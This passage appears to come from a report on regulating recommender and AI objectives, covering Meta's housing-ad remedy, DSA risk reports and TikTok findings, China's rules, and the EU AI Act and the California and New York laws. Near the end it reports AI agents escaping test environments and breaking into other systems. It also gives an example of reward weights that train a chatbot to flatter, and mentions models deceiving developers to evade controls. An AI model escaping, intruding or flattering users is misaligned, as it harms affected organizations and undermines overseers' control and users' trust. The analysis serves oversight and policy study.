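| Share of impressions | 40% | 22% | 28% | 10% |
| Difference | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0 |

The differences add up to 24 points, and the variance is half that, so 12% of the impressions would have to go to a different group for the two rows to match. The ad in the example would exceed both of the agreement's limits, which were 10% and 5%. Meta had to keep a specified percentage of ads within each limit, with separate targets for sex and for race.

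Meta met these targets by adding a multiplier to the bid. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's engineers built the system and tested it in randomized comparisons before using it for all US housing ads. As an ad runs, the VRS periodically measures its variance. A trained model then raises or lowers the bid for the next potential viewer. The model receives a numerical summary of the viewer but not the viewer's race or sex.

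In the apartment example, a multiplier of 1.6 for Ben would raise the ad's total value to 4 × 1.6 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.074, enough to beat the competing ad. A multiplier of 0.7 for Ana would lower its value to 0.066, so she would no longer see it. Either change would bring the audience closer to balance.

Unlike the other remedies so far, the settlement limits the system's results. RealPage's decree restricts the data its software can use, and the order against Trivago restricts how it presents offers. Meta's ad system can still maximize total value, but for housing ads it must keep the skew in who sees them within a numerical limit. Because that limit applies whatever causes the skew, the government did not have to prove what the system's predictions were based on, or wait until anyone fully understood them.

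Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias had never been a question of feasibility but "a question of will." The later results support his claim that it was feasible, although the change had a downside.

### Who checked the numbers

The agreement required an outside reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness to verify Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse and paid it, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. The agreement ruled out any firm that had worked for either side on the case. If Guidehouse wanted information that Meta refused to provide, a court could eventually decide the dispute.

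The Justice Department announced the main targets in January 2023 and gave Meta until the end of that year to reach them. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) compares these targets with Meta's results for May to August 2024.

| Share of housing ads within the limit | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *At least 300 impressions* | | |
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
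| Sex, up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| *More than 1,000 impressions* | | |
| Sex, up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta passed every test, and Guidehouse's own calculations matched the company's exactly. But Guidehouse used totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, so its calculations would not have revealed any miscounted impressions. Guidehouse reduced this risk by testing Meta's methods for sampling users and estimating race on artificial data it had created.

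Meta doesn't ask users their race, so its race figures rely on estimates from surnames and postal areas, with random noise added to protect privacy. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to the probability Meta required before counting someone as a member of a group, but it accepted Meta's 50% cutoff as standard practice. It also calculated that problems such as small samples and missing postal areas could not have changed the outcome, because Meta had beaten the targets by more than the error these problems could cause.

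### Buying ads to test the remedy

Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of ads, since Guidehouse had not bought any. In each pair, they declared one ad as housing, which switches on the VRS, and left the other undeclared. The ads were actually for things like golf, hair products and university courses, because an undeclared housing ad would break Meta's rules. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20, with an audience balanced by race and sex.

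In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. The researchers didn't know the eligible shares that Meta was aiming for, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads with the VRS. This makes it easier for those ads to look close to the target. But all 18 of them had audiences within ten percentage points of 42% Black, whether they advertised golf or hair products, which would be hard to explain if the system had no effect.

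The VRS also reduced the number of people who saw an ad by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12.0%. With a fixed budget, these are largely the same effect. In four of six pairs for the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less often. The VRS had narrowed the gap partly by showing the ad to fewer people, as the multiplier of 0.7 does in the apartment example. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative based on splitting the budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than the VRS, so the loss of reach seems avoidable. Their campaigns were tiny, though, and the results may differ for larger ones.

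The settlement's metric allows this because it measures shares of impressions and has no minimum for how many people see the ad. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. Variance is only a proxy for equal access to housing, so it can improve when access doesn't.

The targets also count every ad equally, however many impressions it gets. Meta could meet a target of 81% while leaving the largest 19% of ads unbalanced. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of political ads that this could exempt 79% of all impressions. They had no evidence that Meta did so, but they could not rule it out from Guidehouse's percentages. A second target based on impressions would close this loophole.

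Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that the company would extend the VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label, the housing version reached an audience that was 43–44% Black. The job and credit versions reached audiences that were 55–60% Black, closer to the 60–65% for the ad without the VRS. This was one ad shown to three audiences, so the result is only suggestive. But housing, where the VRS clearly worked, was the only category in which Meta had to meet numerical targets.

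### After the term ended

The court's supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after the court approved the settlement. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the most recent from late 2024. Neither side appears to have announced an extension or said whether Meta still uses the VRS.

The settlement does not require Meta to keep the system after the term ends. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations also lasted only as long as the agreement, so it could bring a new case about later conduct. That seems unlikely for now, since an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Private groups can still sue under the Fair Housing Act, and they can repeat the matched-ad tests without Meta's permission. Guidehouse's figures would be harder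 for them to reproduce because they depended on Meta reporting on every housing ad it delivered.

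## Risk assessments and audits that the law makes platforms produce

Guidehouse checked Meta's housing ads because a settlement required Meta to pay for a reviewer for four years. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to produce evidence about their algorithms every year, even if nobody has accused them of anything. The first of them had to comply from August 2023. The European Commission shares enforcement with national regulators, and they coordinate through the European Board for Digital Services, which published the *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026).

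### What the Act requires

The Act requires platforms to look for harm, reduce it, and keep a record that others can check, but no article specifies what a feed may maximize.

| Article | Duty | Who gets the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the main ranking parameters and how users can change them | Everyone |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, including those from recommender systems | Regulators, then the public in a version without confidential details |
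| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | As above |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | As above |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't profile the user | Users |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers, and explain algorithms to regulators | Regulators and researchers |
| 69, 72 | Give the Commission access to algorithms and explain them during inspections and monitoring | The Commission |

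Article 27 applies to all but small platforms and requires the least. The company must tell users which criteria matter most in choosing what they see, and why some matter more than others, but it doesn't have to disclose the weights. X could truthfully have listed the same criteria before and after it cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5, a change that would reverse the order of the two posts in the earlier example.

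Article 34 covers risks involving illegal content, fundamental rights, civic debate and elections, and public health, including the wellbeing of minors. A platform has to consider how the design of its recommender systems influences each of these risks. The Commission can therefore win a case by showing that a company did not properly examine a foreseeable risk or did too little about it, whereas the Los Angeles jury had to decide whether Instagram and YouTube had harmed one particular woman.

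Anyone can use the option without profiling to compare two versions of a feed, but several things change at once, as with a chronological feed. Companies can also make it hard to keep the option turned on. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app. Meta said it would appeal.

Article 40 may eventually produce better evidence. Since late October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request data that platforms don't publish. The Commission's rules for these requests mention the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives two groups of users different versions of a product. Researchers have had trouble getting simpler data than this. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI*, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for giving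 researchers inadequate access. Two months earlier, the Commission had reached a preliminary view that TikTok's access for researchers did not really work (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*).

### TikTok's assessment of its own feed

TikTok's 2025 risk report is a good test of the value of a company's self-assessment, because the Commission later investigated the same feed. In the report, TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that showing them many similar videos in a row, which it calls *Concentrated Content*, may harm their wellbeing even if every video follows the rules. This is a significant admission that an authority can hold the company to.

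The measurements are much weaker. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a whole category, Online Engagement Risks, which includes excessive use, repeated exposure, comparing oneself with others, and dangerous challenges. TikTok rated the overall risk "Medium-High" before its safety measures and "Medium" after them. The rating could have fallen this way even if the measures had made dangerous challenges rarer but had no effect on repeated exposure.

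TikTok's main measure against repetition is *dispersion*, which avoids recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. The company does not disclose how many similar videos it allows. To support the lower rating, it cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous activities. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so, as Isola argues, the removals don't show whether users still get repeated videos on the same theme.

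TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) puts the number of EU users at 170 million, so about 1.5% of them had used the filters. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) ask how such a figure could show whether the tool works. Most people may not need a filter, or they may not be able to find it.

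A more useful figure would be the chance that someone who has just watched a diet video gets another within the next 20 videos, with and without dispersion. TikTok can make such comparisons, as it did when it left 10% of its US users on an older feed.

### Figures that TikTok kept inside the company

Chapman and Steinberg compared the EU risk reports with company documents from the US lawsuits and found that TikTok had measured several things it left out of its public report. In internal studies, 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. TikTok also had a category, "objective harmful usage", for people who spent more than six hours a day on the app.

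The documents also show how TikTok balanced safety against engagement. Its global head of research and development wrote that the company could "accept a 5% drop in stay time" from screen-time tools for minors and excessive users. Product managers treated this limit as a *guardrail*, the most that a change may worsen another measure, and tracked it during tests. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, the top tenth of users by time spent were on the app for more than 242 minutes a day, so a 5% drop for a teenager at that threshold is about 12 minutes.

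Zuckerberg was similarly reluctant to accept a material loss of meaningful social interactions, but here the company put a number on the loss it would accept. The guardrail may not have been as strict as it appears. According to an expert for the plaintiffs, the tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. That is close to 5% for the heaviest users, but nearly 10% or more for someone who spends 1.74 hours a day on TikTok, the average for users the company believed to be under 15. Without knowing which users were in the test, an outsider can't tell whether the guardrail limited the tools.

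Other figures from the lawsuits have similar problems. One expert reported that 10 million users spent more than six hours a day on TikTok. This figure is more likely to be worldwide, because TikTok described the group as the top 1%, which would imply a billion users, but Chapman and Steinberg presume that it counts American minors. Most of the released documents also support the plaintiffs' arguments, and some are several years old. Chapman and Steinberg acknowledge these limits, and add that the documents have so far revealed little about the recommender system itself. The documents best support the claim that TikTok could have put much better measurements in its EU reports.

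### The February 2026 findings on addictive design

The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online. Almost two years later, it published its first preliminary findings on the app's design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) summarizes these findings, which cover infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommender system. The Commission argues that by constantly "rewarding" people with new videos, these features put them into "autopilot mode" and can lead to compulsive use.

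Part of the Commission's case is that TikTok disregarded indicators of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. If the figures from the US lawsuits are right, TikTok had already collected such data about American users, which makes this a strong point. The Commission also found that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and that parental controls required more time and skill than many parents could be expected to have.

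The Commission's evidence came from TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, and answers to formal questions, as well as scientific research and interviews with experts. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll after a period of use, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system. The first two changes, like the two-hour limit in Meta's settlement with the states, would restrict how people use the feed without changing how it selects videos. How TikTok should adapt the recommender became clearer in November.

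TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Edward Taelman, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, said the Commission was effectively telling TikTok to design a less "attractive" app, according to Lexology's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*.

### The November 2026 findings on the For You feed

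In July the European Commission added findings about how TikTok protects minors' accounts, and on 6 November 2026 it turned to the recommendations in the For You feed. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed responds to a person's interest in sad videos or videos about body image by recommending more and more of them.

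*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists the accusation was EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. They also said it went deeper into the recommender system than TikTok's settlement with Alabama. The officials deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as those showing what somebody eats in a day. The alleged harm comes from the sequence of videos, so TikTok can't answer by pointing to its removal of bad ones.

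According to the Commission, dispersion does not diversify the feed enough, resetting the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission says the company failed to analyse them properly and to put adequate safeguards in place.

Investigators obtained records from inside TikTok and studied about 20,000 videos, and they consulted specialists in mental health and in how such systems are designed. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is plausible for the questions the Commission was asking. Without seeing the code, an investigator could create two accounts that watch the same diet videos to the end, press "not interested" on only one of them, and count the diet videos each account is shown afterwards. If the two counts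 soon become similar again, the button doesn't work well.

The same method is less useful for explaining why the button fails. TikTok might give viewing time too much weight, treat the button as applying to a single video, or let its effect expire after a few days. Each problem would need a different fix. The Commission has internal documents that may identify the cause, but nobody outside the case can judge how well they do so.

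The 20,000 videos also don't establish how many Europeans end up in a rabbit hole. The American teenager in TikTok's control group saw more than a third as many videos in two weeks. The sample could still be large enough to show how the feed reacts, depending on how the investigators chose the videos and accounts. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, as Volkswagen did for emissions tests. TikTok can examine the evidence in the Commission's file, but independent researchers can't repeat the tests.

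### Taking viewing time out of the feed

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make the controls easier to use, and test its algorithm regularly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026). Unlike RealPage's decree or Meta's settlement with the states, these demands cover the ranking itself.

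An invented formula shows why a feed might override what a user has asked for. Suppose a video's score is its predicted viewing time in seconds, plus 20 times the predicted chance of a like, minus 40 times the predicted chance that the user presses "not interested". A teenager who has watched many diet videos presses the button on several of them, and the predicted chance that she will press it on the next one rises from 2% to 20%.

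| | Diet video | Cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted viewing time | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Predicted chance of a like | 5% | 10% |
| Predicted chance of "not interested" | 20% | 2% |
| Score | 33 | 26.2 |
| Score without viewing time | −7 | 1.2 |

Pressing the button lowers the diet video's score from 40.2 to 33, but it still comes first because she tends to keep watching. If the score left out viewing time, the cooking video would come first by a wide margin.

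The change would not end all rabbit holes. If she had never pressed the button and had a 30% chance of liking the diet video, it would score 5.2 without viewing time and rank above the cooking video again. A like is more deliberate than a pause, but unhappy people may well like sad videos. It is also unclear whether the Commission would let TikTok keep using likes. Martin describes a wish for recommendations based on what users explicitly say they want, while Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, describes giving such preferences "more weight".

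"Disabling viewing time as a signal" could mean changing the coded objective or changing the inputs. TikTok could remove predicted viewing time from the score but still use past viewing to predict likes. The model would then learn that people who linger on diet videos often like them, and some of the old effect would return. Or TikTok could stop feeding past viewing into its models but still rank videos by how long it expects people to watch, estimated from their likes and searches. A final decision would have to cover both the objective and the inputs to achieve what the Commission seems to want.

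TikTok would also lose information, because every video produces a viewing time but few people have set a filter. In the model by Milli and colleagues, even a crude signal can be useful. A feed built on explicit choices would probably have to ask users for them much more often, and recommendations might get worse for people who ignored the questions.

In response to the February findings, the law firm Slaughter and May asked what the Commission must prove before it can force a redesign that might destroy a platform's value to creators and advertisers. This question matters even more for the November demands. Because Article 35 requires measures to be proportionate as well as effective, the Commission would ideally show how much repeated exposure falls when the recommendation algorithm stops using viewing time, and what users lose. A randomized test on a small share of TikTok's European users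 could measure both.

TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", said they misrepresented the platform's architecture, and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". It can now inspect the file and reply in writing, and the Board will give its view before any final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $11 billion based on the $186 billion that TikTok's parent company ByteDance reportedly hoped to take in 2025, but past fines have been far lower. Ströbele Romero reports that the procedure has no fixed deadlines, and that the Commission called TikTok cooperative and would rather solve the problem than impose a fine. In December 2025, TikTok ended a separate case about advertising transparency by making binding commitments.

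### Meta and X

The Commission made findings against Instagram and Facebook in July 2026. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations, much the same features as in TikTok's February case. The proceedings against Meta were still open in November, and on 3 December the Commission added preliminary findings about fraudulent advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the risk had "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual reports for the two platforms. Meta had to write these reports itself. Comparing a company's reports from year to year can show whether it learns from experience, which a single report can't.

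The inquiry into X's recommender system, which began in December 2023, has lasted longest, although X has published more of its code than any of the other platforms. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about the system and recent changes to it, and ordered it to preserve documents about future changes until the end of that year. The preservation order addressed the problem of changing code, which had hampered the Trivago experts.

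X then announced that it would switch to a recommender system based on its AI model Grok. On 26 January 2026, the Commission extended its inquiry to cover the switch, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. It also opened a new case about Grok's other functions on X, after users had prompted it to undress people in photographs. In July the Commission approved X's plan for correcting violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). In November its officials called the TikTok case the first of its kind, so the Commission does not seem to have reached any findings on X's recommender system. Publishing code doesn't meet the duty to assess risks, because the code doesn't show which harms the company looked for or what it found.

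### The KIDS Act and the word "solely"

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. The rule would apply without the Commission having to prove that a particular feed caused harm.

The proposal is still under negotiation. If the final text keeps the word "solely" without setting a minimum weight for other signals, a company could comply and change almost nothing. A feed that gave viewing time 99% of the weight and a survey answer 1% would not rely solely on engagement. Most large platforms already use other signals too, such as a video's age or a penalty for posts that may break the rules. Regulators could avoid this problem by testing whether a child's explicit choice reliably changes the next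 hundred recommendations. The Commission says that on TikTok it often doesn't.

### What critics say about the reports and audits

Liberties and EPD, two European organizations that work on civil liberties and democracy, found that Meta's first reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the platforms have different users and kinds of posts. They also objected that Meta concentrated on posts that violated its policies, which leaves out harm from how the platform ranks permitted posts. In *From First to Second Iteration*, they found that the November 2025 reports showed no substantive change in how the companies dealt with risks to elections and public debate.

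The reports have improved in other areas. TikTok included more statistics in 2025 than in 2024, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's guidelines. But the reports still give many numbers with nothing to compare them to. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but did not make clear how many it had missed. The labels would cover about 95% of AI-generated videos if there were 80 million in total, but only about 15% if there were 500 million.

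X's 2026 report shows how a company can describe a risk correctly but attribute it mostly to others. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made with other companies' tools. The Commission was investigating X over images made with Grok. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualized images of children and argues that the duty to assess risks should have helped prevent them.

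Companies have a reasonable argument for leaving out some details, since someone who knew exactly how many similar videos dispersion allows could post just below the limit. The Commission keeps its tests secret for the same reason. But this doesn't justify withholding the share of minors who use the app at night, because nobody could manipulate the feed with that figure.

The auditors are supposed to catch such omissions. Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous year, and the fee can't depend on the result. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, and it doesn't need the government's consent, as Meta did for Guidehouse. Guidehouse also had numerical targets to check against, while these auditors have to decide whether a measure is "effective" without a figure for how much harm is acceptable.

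Some auditors disagree with their clients. FTI Consulting rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after it again refused to verify ages across the whole site. Pornhub argued that verification would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. A company that rejects its auditor's advice only has to give reasons and describe what it will do instead, so the rating does not force a change unless the Commission acts on it. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) calls for the European Board to examine the companies' reports critically and draw on research by academics and civil society.

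The Commission has used several of these reports as evidence against the companies that wrote them. TikTok had recorded the risk of repetition and Meta had recorded the risk of fraud, so neither company can easily claim that the risk was unforeseeable. Companies could respond by writing less in their reports. The Act discourages this by making an inadequate assessment itself a violation, but regulators can enforce that rule only if they know what an assessment leaves out. US lawsuits have made public some of what TikTok's left out.

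### China's algorithm filings and its ban on inducing addiction

China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since 1 March 2022, under rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies. Companies must tell users the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their recommendation algorithms. They must also let users turn off personalized recommendations, which goes slightly further than the EU's requirement to offer an option without profiling.

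China's rules also require a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to file details of its algorithm, including its type and a self-assessment, within ten working days of launch. In August 2022 the regulator published its first list, which covered 30 algorithms and included entries from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The public entries are short descriptions, and the government keeps the self-assessments private. Chinese regulators may therefore know more about an algorithm at launch than the European Commission does, but the public entries give outsiders much less to criticize than the EU reports do.

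Article 8 of the Chinese rules also prohibits algorithmic models that induce users to become addicted or to spend too much. On paper this is stricter than the Digital Services Act, because it bans a kind of design that the Act only requires companies to assess. But it sets no threshold for addiction. A formula that maximizes viewing time has no term for addiction, so officials still have to judge from the results whether a feed is too compelling. Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), which is trivial for ByteDance, although the authorities can also suspend parts of a service.

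In November 2024 the regulator began a campaign in which it told platforms to stop keeping users hooked by recommending highly similar content, two years before the Commission made almost the same complaint about TikTok. In 2025 Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, published an explanation of how it ranks content. Its formula assigns weights to predicted user actions, much as X's does, but Douyin did not publish a full list of the weights.

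The Chinese rules also have political aims. They require platforms to promote "mainstream values" and restrict how platforms choose trending topics. A filing may help officials find a feed that harms teenagers, or one that spreads news the government dislikes. The self-assessments are secret, so independent researchers can't tell which officials look for more often.

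## What the law asks about the training objectives of frontier models

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess the risks of their feeds, but not to state the formula that ranks posts. The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to state an objective function. Its *Annex XI* requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to record "what the model is designed to optimise for", along with its training methods, its key design choices and the reasons for them.

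The annex leaves room for short answers. Developers must supply the information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and this item only "as applicable". Developers train a language model in several stages with different objectives, and the annex doesn't specify whether they must describe each objective.

### Who writes the answer and who reads it

The duty falls on the *provider*, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Companies outside the EU are covered too. In its guidance, the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Frontier models are far above that threshold. A company that keeps a model in-house may still have the duty, because the Commission also counts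 a model as on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential to a service for others.

A company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and then it has to document only what it changed. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much an objective has changed. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model, and a company that makes a companion app then retrains it with 10²² operations to keep users talking for longer. The company has used one three-hundredth of the original computation, so it would not have to document its new objective, even though that objective may largely determine how the chatbot treats people.

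Few people can read what a developer records about its model's training objectives. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request this information, and national authorities can ask the Office to request it for them. Businesses that build products on the model get some of the documentation, but not this part. The public gets none of the documentation unless the developer chooses to publish it.

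Some open models are exempt from the documentation requirement. The developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence, without charging for it, and publish its *weights* (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, so the largest open models still need the documentation. A smaller model's weights do not reveal what its developer rewarded in training, although the exemption seems to assume that openness makes the documentation unnecessary. Twitter, by contrast, published its ranking formula without the trained models.

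### What the documentation form asks for

Most of the relevant providers have signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that explains how to comply. Its transparency chapter includes a form they can fill in. The question about optimization is part of an item on the training process, which has a recommended length of 400 words and covers everything from the training stages to the main assumptions. Providers give their reasons for key design choices in a separate item, in about 200 words. The form calls for a "general" description rather than the "detailed description" specified in the annex.

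The form's sample answer describes two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word, and the answer gives the coded objective, which is the exact mathematical measure of error that training reduces. In the second, the developer trains the model on human preferences, and the answer gives a stated purpose: "to align the model with human values and make it more useful". The sample omits whose preferences they were, what instructions those people had, and how training turned their choices into a score.

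No item in the form covers reward models or reward design. The closest is an item on data, which includes annotation methods and resources and so could include the people who rate answers. A developer could volunteer more, or it could follow the sample answer and leave out the most important part of the objective.

An example shows how much could be missing. Suppose a developer scores each answer by combining predictions of what trained raters would prefer and whether users would click "thumbs up". A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan.

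| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval by raters | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Predicted chance of a thumbs up | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Score, 10% weight on thumbs up | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Score, 40% weight on thumbs up | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Training favours candour with the first set of weights and flattery with the second, but the sample answer's sentence about human preferences would be true of both.

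The Code's separate chapter on safety and security calls for developers of models with systemic risk to provide a specification of how they intend the model to behave, including the principles it should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. This is more informative than a sentence about usefulness, but it is still a stated purpose. Annex XI also requires these developers to describe, where applicable, alignment and fine-tuning, meaning the later training that adjusts a model's behaviour. An official could reasonably rely on that wording to ask about rewards.

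A completed form is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and signatories promise to give the AI Office any additional information it needs for its work. They also promise to update their documentation and keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. These records could help an investigator work out which version of a system was running when, which the Trivago experts had trouble doing. But the old versions may all contain the same sentence if the answer mentions only "human preferences".

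### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the powers by article:

- Under Article 91, the Office can request documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and demand access for that purpose.
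- Under Article 93, it can require corrective measures, and even have a model withdrawn from the market.
- Under Article 101, it can impose fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Office can use Article 92 when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. Access can include source code as well as the interface that customers use. It is less clear whether access extends to the reward model, a separate program that the finished product doesn't need. Officials with only the finished model could measure how often it flatters people, but they would have to ask the developer what the training had rewarded.

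The Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" before using its formal powers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Companies may answer more frankly in these dialogues than they would to a legal demand, but outsiders cannot know what they said.

Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay the rules on high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Annex XI and the Office's powers over models unchanged, but gave the Office new powers over AI *systems*, the products built around models, if the same company makes both or if the system is part of a very large platform. For these products, officials can inspect premises in the EU, question staff, and order a company to keep data and explain how the system works. An order to keep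 data could especially help officials learn a system's objective, since Facebook staff lost an internal tool that had explained their ranking.

The Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a violation before it opens a formal investigation, but it can use these powers earlier. It can use them only to enforce the Act, which has no general rule about what a chatbot may maximize. The closest rule is the ban on manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Evidence about a model's training reward would help prove such a case, but regulators could win without it because the ban applies whether distortion is the objective or the effect.

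### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

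More requests followed after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments in the summer and broke into other organizations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

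None of these accounts mentions training objectives. Asking why an agent broke into another company's computers could well lead the Office to ask what the agent's training had rewarded, but it might first have to establish that it has jurisdiction. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. If they are right, the Office may have little power to examine an objective while a model is still in training. It could ask about the objective once the model was on the market, but changing it then would mean retraining the model.

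### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses and the results of their risk assessments.

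New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers record what the model optimizes? | Yes, in general terms | No | No |
| Who sees the main documents? | AI Office, on request | The public | The public |
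| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Neither state law covers training objectives directly. California's comes close by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer must describe what the model did but need not explain what in its training might have led to it.

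California also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework that training never rewards a model for hiding its reasoning, the state could have grounds to ask for the reward code, just as an Australian court had reason to examine Trivago's ranking because of its advertising. A developer can avoid such requests by making no promises about its rewards.

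### Inquiries into chatbots built for engagement

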